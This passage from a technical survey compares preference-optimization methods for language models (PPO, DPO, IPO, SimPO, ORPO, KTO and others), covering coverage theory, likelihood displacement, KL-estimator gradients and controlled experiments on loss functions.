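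The example depends on a reference probability of exactly zero, which real language models almost never assign. When the probability is small but not zero, how well PPO is protected depends on $\beta$. Suppose the reference model gives the third response 1% of the time, and the reward model, which has no data on that response, wrongly scores it 1 and the other two −1. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy gives the third response about 7% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, it gives the third response almost every time.

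The DPO loss does not push probability toward the missing response either, so its probability depends on how the network generalizes. In a simulation with eight prompts, eight responses and small neural networks, Xu and colleagues found that DPO raised the probability of one missing response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated missing responses, but the KL penalty kept their probabilities low under PPO.

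### How much the data must cover

The example is arguably unrealistic, because a preference without exceptions implies an infinite reward gap. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) instead keep the true rewards finite. They assume that DPO's implied rewards are almost exactly right, on average, for responses that the reference model gives.

DPO can still fail. Suppose there are three responses, the reference model never gives the third, and the first has a reward 1 higher than the second. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy gives the first two probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269. A policy that gives the three responses probabilities of 0.724, 0.266 and 0.010 has the same DPO loss, because the ratio between the first two is the same. But its KL divergence from the reference model is infinite, so its value under the objective is minus infinity.

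Song and colleagues measure coverage by the largest factor by which a policy can raise any response's probability above the reference model's:

$$\max_{x,y}\; \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C$$

Global coverage requires this bound for every policy, including one that always gives the same response, so every response must have a reference probability of at least $1/C$. A 50-token response in which each token has a probability of one half requires a $C$ of about $10^{15}$. Local coverage requires the bound only for policies within some KL divergence of the reference model.

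They prove that DPO and IPO can fail without global coverage, while local coverage is enough for reinforcement learning with a reward model. The proof for reinforcement learning needs the reward model's scores to stay between $-R'$ and $R'$, as developers often ensure by clipping or normalizing them. The trained policy must do at least as well on the training objective as the reference model, which pays no penalty. Its gain in average reward, at most $2R'$, must therefore cover its penalty:

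$$\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \le 2R'$$

DPO has no such limit, because its implied reward is $\beta$ times a log-ratio, which can grow without bound.

The theorem shows which method is safer but not by how much. With scores between −1 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the limit on the KL divergence is 20, which still allows very large changes in the probability of individual responses. Song and colleagues note that the constant for local coverage can also be exponentially large.

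Song and colleagues tested their diagnosis by adding one term to DPO. The resulting hybrid method, HyPO, samples responses from the current policy and uses them to penalize the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. It needs no reward model and no labels for the samples. On a summarization task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO raised the GPT-4-judged win rate from DPO's 44.4% to 50.5% and reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49. A smaller model showed the same pattern. Since the runs ended at different divergences, a larger $\beta$ might have given DPO some of this gain. HyPO still scored below published PPO results on the task, and Song and colleagues conclude that coverage may not explain all of PPO's advantage.

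### Preferences that look certain

Even for responses that the data cover, a small number of labels can misrepresent how strongly annotators prefer one to another. Suppose 80% of annotators would prefer one of two responses. With three labels, there is a 51% chance that all three favor the preferred response, and with a single label the observed preference is always unanimous.

DPO stops adjusting the policy on a pair of responses only when the win rate implied by the policy matches the observed one. If the observed rate is 100%, the two never match, and the loss keeps falling as the rejected response's probability approaches zero. A larger $\beta$ changes only how quickly the probability approaches zero. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) therefore argue in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the KL constraint weakens as preferences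 become more certain. In practice, developers can limit this by stopping training early.

A reward model would also have to assign infinite rewards to fit a unanimous preference exactly. In practice, reward models underfit, partly because developers regularize them, so their scores stay finite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that this underfitting makes PPO more robust. Both $\beta$ and the reward model's imperfect fit thus restrain PPO.

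Their own remedy, identity preference optimization (IPO), replaces the reward in the objective with the probability of beating a response drawn from a fixed distribution. This probability can't exceed 1, so the KL penalty always matters. The loss for a pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^{2}$$

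The target $1/(2\beta)$ comes from the tilted optimum. Suppose there are only two equally common responses and one always wins. If a response matched against itself counts as half a win, the winner beats a random draw 75% of the time and the loser does so 25% of the time. Dividing the difference, 0.5, by $\beta$ gives the target. Unlike DPO, IPO penalizes a policy for exceeding the target.

For each loss, the next table gives the minimizing gap between the two log-ratios at $\beta = 0.1$. The columns are best compared by how they grow, because the two methods balance the KL penalty against different quantities.

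| Share of comparisons won | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100% | No limit | 5.0 |

The fixed target has two drawbacks. With one label per pair, IPO's target gap is 5 whether the preferred response was slightly or much better. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) describes this as amplifying the training signal on hard pairs and damping it on easy ones. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that the target is also relative to the reference model. If the reference model makes the rejected response 1,000 times as likely as the preferred one, a model that reaches the gap of 5 still makes the rejected response about seven times as likely.

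IPO does not solve the coverage problem either. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) explains that both IPO and DPO limit the ratio of the probabilities of the two responses in a pair, but do not keep either probability near its reference value.

### When the preferred response becomes less likely

Because the DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, it can fall while both responses become less likely. Suppose the preferred response has a probability of 0.3 and the rejected one 0.2, and training changes these to 0.1 and 0.01. The ratio rises from 1.5 to 10, which lowers the loss, but the total probability of all other responses rises from 0.5 to 0.89. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*, and define it as a fall in the average log-probability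 of the preferred responses while training reduces the loss.

Displacement can be desirable. If both responses in a pair are mediocre, a better policy gives both less probability. Song and colleagues simulated 100 responses described by shared features, with training pairs drawn from only 50 of them and the best response left out. Both DPO and online reinforcement learning made the best response more likely and the preferred responses in the training data less likely. When the responses had no features in common, DPO still moved probability to unseen responses, but it could not favor good ones over bad ones.

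Razin and colleagues found harmful displacement even with one prompt per run and one-word answers. They trained the language model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never". Averaged over ten runs with different prompts, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the answers that became more likely.

They explain this through the vectors that a model uses to represent words. To separate two answers, DPO moves the model's internal state along the difference between their vectors, and any other word whose vector points the same way gains probability. In a simplified example, the answers lie on a single scale of negation, with "Yes" at −2, "No" at 2 and "Never" at 3. Favoring "No" over "Never" means moving down the scale, which favors "Yes" most of all. If the initial probabilities are 0.05 for "Yes", 0.85 for "No" and 0.10 for "Never", one unit of movement changes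 them to 0.75, 0.24 and 0.01. The loss falls because "No" is now 23 times as likely as "Never", up from 8.5 times.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the model's hidden embeddings, its internal vectors at each position. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of these vectors over the preferred and rejected responses, the score is $\langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$. They trained models on groups of 512 pairs, with scores that differed between groups. Preferred responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict how much probability they lost.

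Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO to refuse unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%. The model already refused most of these requests, so in over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals. Training on two similar refusals moved probability toward compliance, as training on "No" and "Never" had moved it toward "Yes". Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized similarity scores prevented the drop. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented it, but filtering raised refusal rates more.

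The model had generated both responses in each pair before training began, so sampling from the starting policy does not prevent displacement. Continuing to sample during training could help, because an online method would encounter compliant answers as they became more common and could lower their probability, provided the reward model scored them poorly.

### What each method keeps near the reference model

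The phrase "KL constraint" therefore covers quite different restraints.

| Method | What training holds near the reference model | Where the restraint applies |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | The probabilities of individual responses | Responses sampled from the policy |
| DPO and IPO | The ratio between two responses | Pairs in the dataset |
| HyPO | Both of these | Pairs in the dataset and new samples |
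| SimPO | Nothing | Nowhere |

*SimPO* (2024) eliminates the reference model. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) gives the method's reward as the policy's average log-probability per token, multiplied by $\beta$. Let $m(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,/\,|y|$ be that average, where $|y|$ is the response's length in tokens. The loss is then

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,m(y_w) - m(y_l)\,] - \gamma\big)$$

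where $\gamma$ is a margin by which the preferred response should lead. Here $\beta$ only scales the scores and puts no price on moving away from the SFT model. The distance that the policy travels depends on the data and on the number and size of the training steps.

### How the estimate of KL changes the gradient

Reinforcement learning runs can also differ in what their KL penalty does, even when they report the same $\beta$. Training code can't sum over all possible responses, so it estimates the KL divergence from samples. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compare two common estimators. For a sampled token, let $\rho$ be its probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. Then

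$$K_1 = -\log \rho, \qquad K_3 = \rho - 1 - \log \rho$$

Both estimators give the correct KL divergence on average, and $K_3$ usually varies less. But training uses the gradient, which is the direction in which the penalty changes the policy, and an estimator that is correct on average can still give the wrong gradient.

Changing the policy changes both the KL estimate for each sampled token and which tokens the policy samples. PPO subtracts the estimate from the reward, which accounts only for the change in sampling, while GRPO adds it to the loss, which accounts only for the change in the estimate. For $K_1$, the change in the estimate averages to zero, so the reward version is exact and the loss version does not restrain the policy on average.

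Consider a policy that chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, while the reference model gives each 0.5. Both estimators give a KL divergence of 0.193. The next table shows the average gradient with respect to the first token's logit, the number the model converts into that token's probability. A positive value means the penalty pushes the policy back toward the reference model. The last column gives the results that Shah and colleagues report.

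| Estimator and placement | Average gradient in the example | Training of language models |
|---|---|---|
| $K_1$ in the reward | 0.222, the exact value | Stable |
| $K_1$ in the loss | 0 | Often unstable |
| $K_3$ in the reward | −0.078 | Partial or complete collapse |
| $K_3$ in the loss | 0.300 | Stable |

With $K_3$ in the reward, the penalty in this example pushes the policy away from the reference model. With $K_3$ in the loss, the usual choice in GRPO, the gradient at each token is that of the forward divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$. This also pulls the policy toward the reference model, but the objective differs from the one PPO and DPO share in theory.

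Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with checkable answers. They used RLOO throughout and changed only the KL term. The exact version, with $K_1$ in the reward, did better than the version with $K_3$ in the loss. For Qwen2.5-7B at $\beta = 0.05$, the average relative gain was 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions, which were outside the training subject. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gains were 16% on mathematics and 4% on science.

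The strength of the penalty may explain part of this difference. The same $\beta$ produces gradients of different sizes, as in the example, and lower values of $\beta$ gave better results with both estimators. The exact gradient also requires samples from the current policy. When the policy had changed since generating its training responses, none of the four versions was exact, but the two stable ones still helped prevent collapse.

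### Why a reward model helps without new information

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask why online training would have any advantage over DPO. The reward model learns from the same preference pairs that DPO uses directly, so it can't contain more information about what annotators want than those pairs do. Using it to score new responses from the policy adds no human judgments.

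They support this with a theorem. If the reward model can represent exactly the same reward functions as the policy's log-probabilities, and optimization is exact, online and offline training have the same solutions, regardless of how much data there is or what it covers. When training uses a reference model, the theorem also requires that the policy can represent those solutions. The result is compatible with the coverage theory of Song and colleagues because that theory assumes the reward model's scores are bounded, while DPO's implied rewards have no such bound.

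Their experiments nonetheless found a clear advantage for online training. On a summarization task, they used the DPO loss and the same hyperparameters for both versions, so the difference between PPO's loss and DPO's can't explain the advantage. The offline version learned from human preference pairs. For the online version, they trained a reward model on those pairs, starting from the same SFT model, then sampled 25 summaries per prompt and made a new pair from the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. With GPT-4o as the judge, online training had a win rate 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap stayed about the same when they reduced the amount of preference data.

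Swamy and colleagues offer evidence against several explanations for the gap between online and offline DPO. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the win rate, which counts against the idea that extra samples make optimization easier. They argue that regularization can't explain the gap either, because both versions used the same regularizer. This argument is weaker, since DPO's regularizer acts on the responses in its training pairs, and those responses differed between the two versions.

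Their own explanation is that judging a response is easier to learn than generating one. Suppose annotators want a summary to mention a deadline exactly once. A judge can read the finished summary and count. A policy has to choose each word with the rest of the summary still unwritten, so it must learn how every choice affects the chance of ending with one mention. Formally, with $\beta = 1$ and no reference model, the best policy's probability for a next token $a$ after the text $s$ is proportional to $\exp Q(s,a)$, where

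$$Q(s,a) = \log \sum_{y \text{ continuing } s,a} e^{r(y)}$$

The reward $r$ may be a simple rule, but $Q$ combines the value of $r$ over every possible continuation. DPO has to learn $Q$ from the preference pairs, whereas online training learns $r$ from them and then uses computation to find a policy that earns high reward.

This answer assumes that neural networks can learn simple rules from fewer examples than complicated ones. If so, training a reward model first narrows the search to policies that are optimal for some simple rule. The advantage comes from this built-in bias toward simple rules, so the reward model needs no additional information about annotators.

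Swamy and colleagues tested the claim fairly directly by training two models on the same data from the same starting point. One was a standard reward model, and the other had to score text as a sum of token log-probabilities. The standard model predicted held-out preferences more accurately and chose better summaries in best-of-n. Adding DPO's reference model to the second model reduced its accuracy further. Reward models much smaller than the policy worked about as well in best-of-n as ones the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries is relatively simple.

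They also looked for tasks on which the advantage should disappear. Writing a two-word summary is hardly more complicated than judging one, and another round of online training improved the offline model's win rate on this task by only about 1 point. They then replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a metric based on how much of a human-written summary's wording appears, in order, in the model's summary. A judge would need to know the human-written summary, and anyone who knew it could copy it. Online training did not improve the model here, but another pass of offline DPO improved it slightly, so the model had not reached its limit.

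These results fit the explanation, but they also fit others. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than long ones, so the preference pairs cover them better, and coverage theory would also predict a smaller gap. On ROUGE-L, a reward model without access to the human-written summary may be too inaccurate to help. The source of the responses also mattered in another of their tests. When the offline pairs came from the SFT model itself, with GPT-4o as the annotator, one round of online training from that model only matched offline DPO. A further round of online training, starting from the offline DPO model, still improved it, even though the reward model had learned from the same pairs.

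## Experiments that change only the loss function

The most direct test of a loss is to train copies of one model on the same preference pairs, each copy with a different loss. Researchers have proposed dozens of replacements for DPO's loss, usually claiming that theirs work better. In two large comparisons from 2026, no replacement clearly and consistently beat DPO. Both held the data constant but not always the regularizer, because some replacements also remove the reference model.

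### Three replacements for DPO's loss

DPO's implied reward for a response depends on how much more likely the response is under the trained model than under the reference model, but the trained model generates responses according to their probability alone. The response with the higher reward can therefore be the less likely one. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a probability of 1% and the rejected one 20%, and training changes these to 3% and 10%. The preferred response now has the higher reward, but the model still produces the rejected one more than three times as often. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* describes such mismatches as common in DPO.

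SimPO removes the mismatch by scoring a response as $\beta \log p(y)$, where $p(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}$ is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. *MDPO* (2025) says this averaging is meant to keep the policy from drifting toward longer but worse responses. The score of the preferred response $y_w$ should exceed that of the rejected response $y_l$ by a margin $\gamma$. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) derives that the loss therefore keeps pushing strongly until $\log p(y_w)$ exceeds $\log p(y_l)$ by $\gamma/\beta$.

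ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) saves a training stage. It starts from a base model that has had no SFT, and it adds a preference term to the SFT loss:

$$-\log p(y_w) - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{p(y_w)}{1-p(y_w)} - \log \frac{p(y_l)}{1-p(y_l)}\right)$$

The SFT term trains the model to imitate the preferred response, and the other term raises that response's odds relative to the rejected one. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The method needs no reference model.

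KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, does without pairs. Many products collect only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single response. Let $s(y)$ be the logarithm of the response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model, and let $z$ be an estimate of the policy's current KL divergence. With equal weight on good and bad responses, the loss is

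$$\sigma\big(\beta(z - s(y))\big) \text{ for a good response}, \qquad \sigma\big(\beta(s(y) - z)\big) \text{ for a bad one}$$

Training therefore raises $s(y)$ above $z$ for good responses and lowers it below $z$ for bad ones. If the dataset consists of pairs, developers label the preferred response in each pair good and the rejected one bad.

### Eight losses, each with its own tuning

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) compared eight losses under a shared two-stage protocol. The main experiment trained Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, first with SFT on about 208,000 UltraChat dialogues, then on about 61,000 UltraFeedback preference pairs. A parallel experiment on mathematics used Qwen 2.5 at 7B and 14B.

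ORPO and a similar one-stage loss, ASFT, did not fit the protocol, so Gorbatovski and colleagues removed the SFT term from both and started from an SFT model instead. In a preliminary test on the 8B model, this raised ORPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 14.8% to 24.1%, close to DPO's 23.4%. AlpacaEval 2 uses a language model to compare answers with those of a fixed baseline, and the win rates here correct for the judge's preference for long answers. Most of ORPO's gap to DPO therefore came from how it combined the training stages. Gorbatovski and colleagues also multiplied the log-odds in both losses by a coefficient $\beta$, by analogy with DPO. In the main experiment on the 8B model, tuning $\beta$ added 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT.

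Each loss then had its own search over at least six values of $\beta$, usually combined with three or four learning rates. The best $\beta$ for the 8B model ranged from 0.0003 to 1 across losses, so a comparison at one shared value would have left most losses badly tuned.

The next table gives the best result for each loss, in percent. Pairwise losses depend on the difference between the two responses' scores, while pointwise losses push each score up or down separately. The mathematics columns show averages over six benchmarks with checkable answers.

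| Loss | Type | AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3B | AlpacaEval 2, Llama 8B | Mathematics, Qwen 7B | Mathematics, Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 5.02 | 10.27 | 22.16 | 23.99 |
| DPO | Pairwise | 11.43 | 26.82 | 30.17 | 32.78 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 11.24 | 28.18 | 29.96 | 32.27 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 10.56 | 27.65 | 28.92 | 31.48 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 10.67 | 28.25 | 29.66 | 32.77 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 10.36 | 23.15 | 28.37 | 30.81 |
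| NCA | Pointwise | 10.33 | 23.21 | 28.61 | 30.79 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 10.62 | 23.19 | 29.36 | 30.97 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 10.63 | 20.82 | 29.03 | 30.78 |

No loss clearly beat DPO. On Llama 8B, three losses scored above it, but by at most 1.4 points, and each score has a standard error of about 0.8. ORPO's first place there also depended on one lucky setting. Averaged over each loss's three best settings, it scored 25.7 and DPO scored 26.2. The pairwise losses differed more on Mistral 7B, where SimPO won 22.3% of comparisons on ArenaHard, a benchmark of harder prompts, and IPO won 15.9%. On AlpacaEval 2, IPO did better.

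The gap between pairwise and pointwise losses was larger. On Llama 8B, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise one on both AlpacaEval 2 and ArenaHard, by an average of 5.1 and 4.9 points respectively. If the grouping were unrelated to quality, the chance of such a complete split would be 1 in 70 on any one benchmark. The same split appeared on Mistral 7B and Qwen 14B but not on Llama 3B or Qwen 7B, where the groups overlapped. It was also absent on a simple summarization task, where seven of the eight losses had win rates between 90% and 93%.

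Gorbatovski and colleagues also plotted win rate against measured KL divergence, to check whether a loss did better only by moving the policy further. On Llama 8B, the pairwise losses reached higher win rates, though the confidence intervals overlapped. On the 3B model, they were not clearly separated from the other losses. The evidence that pairwise losses do better is therefore weaker at equal divergence than in a comparison of best scores.

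They attribute the gap to a side effect of scoring responses separately. If a policy scores the preferred response 2 and the rejected response 1, lowering both scores by 1.5 leaves the ranking and a pairwise loss unchanged, but reduces ASFT's loss, $-\log\sigma(r_w) - \log\sigma(-r_l)$, from 1.44 to 0.95. Training with a pointwise loss may therefore use a model's limited capacity on such shifts instead of on pairs it still ranks wrongly. In a simulation with very small neural networks, the gap opened at three hidden units and closed above four, where a network had enough capacity to both shift the scores and correct the rankings. The gap appeared only when some prompts had higher scores overall than others.

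The paper's best-controlled test used the same score in both kinds of loss. With the score from AlphaPO, the pairwise loss led the pointwise one by 0.23 points on Qwen 7B and 2.35 on Qwen 14B. With a score based on the forward KL divergence, it led by 0.30 on the 7B model and 0.89 on the 14B. But the pairwise loss with the forward-KL score was 4.39 points below DPO on Qwen 14B, which counts against the paper's general conclusion that the choice of score is secondary.

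### Twenty losses at default settings

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) covered more losses with much less tuning. Its largest experiment trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct with DPO and 19 variants, running each loss once on each of five random seeds. Each variant used its published default settings. The preference pairs came from the model's own attempts at GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems, and Li measured each trained model's accuracy on held-out GSM8K problems.

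DPO averaged 49.8%. Eleven variants scored higher, led by ORPO at 53.9%, but none of their leads was statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. SimPO averaged 38.2%, 11.5 points below DPO, and was the only variant that differed significantly from it.

Li also trained models of four sizes with a smaller group of methods. The table gives their GSM8K accuracy in percent. The last column uses a more lenient way of reading the answers.

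| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 7B, lenient scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 | – |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 | 81.0 |
| SGRPO (online) | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – | – |

SimPO came last at the three smaller sizes and first at 7B. SGRPO, a version of GRPO, led DPO by 8.9 points at 1.5B but trailed it slightly at 0.5B. That lead can't be attributed to the loss, because SGRPO also sampled new responses during training and ran without a KL penalty.

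At 1.5B, the best and worst methods differed by 19.3 points on GSM8K, but by only 0.54 points on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 0.47 on the average of three general benchmarks. Li concludes that the choice of algorithm matters mainly on the trained task. But no method moved the general-benchmark average more than 0.3 points from the untrained model's, so the gap between methods there could only be small. All the training pairs concerned arithmetic, so the experiments also can't show whether the losses would differ on human preferences about tone or helpfulness.

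### Why SimPO's rank changed

Li ran SimPO with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, so $\gamma/\beta$ was 5. Gorbatovski and colleagues give the recommended ratio as 0.5, which sets a target where the preferred response's average token probability is about 1.6 times the rejected one's. A ratio of 5 raises that target to 148 times. Because no probability can exceed 1, the policy can meet this target only by lowering the rejected response's average token probability below 0.7%. The low $\beta$ also keeps the loss's push to widen the gap nearly constant. When the preferred response's average token log-probability is 2 higher than the rejected one's, the push is still at 57% of its maximum, compared with 18% at $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$.

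Other work suggests much higher values of $\beta$. In the mathematics runs of Gorbatovski and colleagues, SimPO did best at $\beta = 20$, and *SimPO* mentions better results at 10 in some cases. *$\xi$-DPO* (2026) proposes a replacement partly because SimPO's two settings are hard to choose. Li defends default settings as realistic and doubts that tuning would change the conclusion. That seems too confident for SimPO, whose 11.5-point deficit is best read as a result about one unusual setting.

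When losses are compared at fixed settings, their ranking can also reverse between model sizes. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of five sizes with DPO alone, varying the learning rate and $\beta$. At 4B parameters, they estimate that the best setting would beat the worst in 84.5% of comparisons, whereas DPO's improvement over the SFT model corresponds to a 73.3% win rate. For the nine settings used at every size, the rankings at 0.6B and 1.7B correlated negatively with those at 4B and above. Changing the preference data also reordered the settings, and at 8B and 14B the best of the nine on one dataset was the worst on another. Mahadik and colleagues trained each setting only once, so noise may account for some of the reordering. Still, if the order of settings for a single loss can reverse as models grow,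 so can the order of two losses at fixed settings.

The scoring rule explains another part of SimPO's rise. Li's main results use strict scoring, which counts an answer only if it appears in the expected format. Under lenient scoring, SimPO drops from first to fourth of the five methods at 7B, and DPO comes first. SimPO is the only method at that size that scores higher under the strict rule than the lenient one. For some answers that the strict rule marked correct, the lenient rule must have picked out a different number, perhaps from text after the answer, so good formatting alone can't explain the pattern.

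Format matters even more at 3B. Before training, the 3B model scored 10.7% under strict scoring and 62.9% under lenient scoring, which is why it appears worse than the 1.5B model in the table. In the original run, DPO raised the strict score to 16.5% but lowered the lenient one to 42.9%. A reader who saw only the strict scores would conclude that DPO had improved the model's arithmetic.

The 7B runs also differed from the others in using LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the model's weights and trains small added matrices. This restricts how the model can change, which might help a loss like SimPO's that doesn't use a reference model to limit such changes. Li trained 3B models with both LoRA and full fine-tuning and found little difference, with SimPO scoring 6.9% each way. That makes LoRA a less likely explanation for the reversal at 7B, but Li could not run full fine-tuning at that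 size.

The 7B ranking also rests on very few independent runs. A software bug had given every supervised run the same data order regardless of its seed, so repeated runs produced identical models. Li fixed the bug and repeated the comparison at 1.5B and 3B, but not at 7B. At 1.5B, the fix lowered SimPO's score from 43.4% to 38.7%, a larger drop than its 2-point lead over DPO at 7B.

With proper tuning, SimPO can beat DPO on some measures. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) built nine sets of preference pairs from the same prompts and trained an 8B model on each set with DPO, IPO and SimPO. Averaged over four benchmarks, SimPO gained more than DPO on seven of the nine sets. On one of those seven, it gained 18.1 points and DPO gained 3.6. Nearly all of this advantage came from AlpacaEval 2. Without that benchmark, DPO had the higher average on seven of the nine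 sets, and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions, DPO did better on all nine. The search also covered 96 combinations of settings for SimPO but only 12 for DPO. For personalized text generation, *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found DPO more stable and more effective than its variants.

### What a null result leaves open

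Li found no variant significantly better than DPO. This doesn't show that the variants perform equally well, because variation between runs can hide a real difference.

With 19 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, about one would appear significant by chance even if all the losses were equally good. Li therefore applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons and here requires a p-value below 0.26%. ORPO's lead of 4.1 points had a p-value of 1.3%, which would have been significant in a single planned comparison but was not after the correction.

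The reported means and standard deviations give an uncorrected 95% confidence interval of about 1.3 to 6.9 points for ORPO's lead over DPO. At the corrected threshold, the interval widens to roughly −2 to +10, so ORPO could be slightly worse than DPO or far better.

Li states that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1 point. Accuracy varied too much between runs for that, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points for DPO. If two loss functions both vary that much, the corrected test with five runs each has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference only if it is nearly 8 points. It would detect a true gain of 4 points about one time in six. The runs may also not have been fully independent, because for 12 of the 20 loss functions the final training loss was identical on all five seeds.

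The experiment could detect SimPO's large deficit, but it would usually miss an improvement of a few points. Li's estimate that the choice of loss makes a difference of about 1 point is more precise than these data support.

To show that two losses perform alike, an experimenter would decide beforehand what difference is negligible, perhaps 1 point, and train enough copies of the model for the whole confidence interval to fall within that margin. Neither Li nor Gorbatovski and colleagues did this. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' results for Llama 8B, ORPO's lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 has a rough 95% interval of −0.8 to 3.6 points, which doesn't account for variation between training runs. A large advantage for ORPO is therefore unlikely on this benchmark, but a gain of 2 or 3 points remains possible.

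## Experiments that compare PPO, DPO and sampling methods on the same data

Comparisons of PPO with DPO change more than the loss function. Even with the same preference labels, DPO learns from the labeled responses, while PPO learns from new responses that the model generates during training. "The same data" therefore means only the same labels. The best-known comparisons date from 2024 and used Llama 1, Llama 2 and Pythia models, which newer models have long since surpassed, so their absolute scores are outdated. Their rankings of the methods also conflict, sometimes on the same dataset.

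### PPO and DPO with the same labels

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared PPO and DPO on five preference datasets in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They started each run from Tülu 2 13B, a Llama 2 model trained with SFT, and used at most 60,908 pairs per dataset. In pilot runs, they tried several values of $\beta$ for both methods, several learning rates for DPO, and several batch sizes and training lengths for PPO, then kept the best settings. The next table gives PPO's score minus DPO's, in points. The average also includes factuality and instruction following, where the mean differences were −0.1 and +0.1.

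| Preference dataset | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Average of six categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 0.0 | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.7 | +12.1 | +1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | +1.0 | +1.7 | −2.0 | −0.6 | +0.1 |
| Nectar | +5.4 | +6.6 | −8.0 | −0.7 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | +1.1 | +1.8 | +2.2 | −0.1 | +1.2 |
| Mean | +1.3 | +2.9 | −2.5 | +2.3 | +0.7 |

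Coding is the only area where PPO leads DPO on all five datasets. Its safety lead comes almost entirely from Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers vote on chatbot answers and apparently favor more toxic ones. Training on those votes lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. On the other four datasets, PPO scored an average of 0.2 points lower than DPO on safety.

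PPO's overall lead of 0.7 points is barely statistically significant (p is about 0.04 in a paired t-test on the five averages). Ivison and colleagues report two scores for PPO on UltraFeedback with the same setup, 62.2 and 61.7, so run-to-run variation may be nearly as large as the lead.

Changing the dataset had a much larger effect than changing the algorithm. When Ivison and colleagues trained the same model with DPO on 14 datasets, its average score ranged from 51.5 with Chatbot Arena's 2024 votes to 61.0 with UltraFeedback, compared with 56.8 before preference training. Without the two Chatbot Arena datasets, the range was still 4.8 points. A change in labeling could matter as much as the algorithm. Choosing UltraFeedback's pairs by the average of separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness, instead of by one overall score, raised DPO's result by 0.7 points. The strength of the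 models that wrote the responses made little difference, with average scores of 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5 for subsets from the strongest, middling and weakest models.

Replacing the 13B reward model with a 70B one trained on the same pairs raised PPO's average only slightly, from 62.2 to 62.8, and most of the gain came from arithmetic. The same replacement raised the average for best-of-16, on a smaller set of benchmarks, from 56.9 to 61.1. Training the 13B reward model on about four times as many pairs raised its score on RewardBench, a test of reward models, from 61.0 to 79.8, but PPO's average fell from 62.2 to 61.6.

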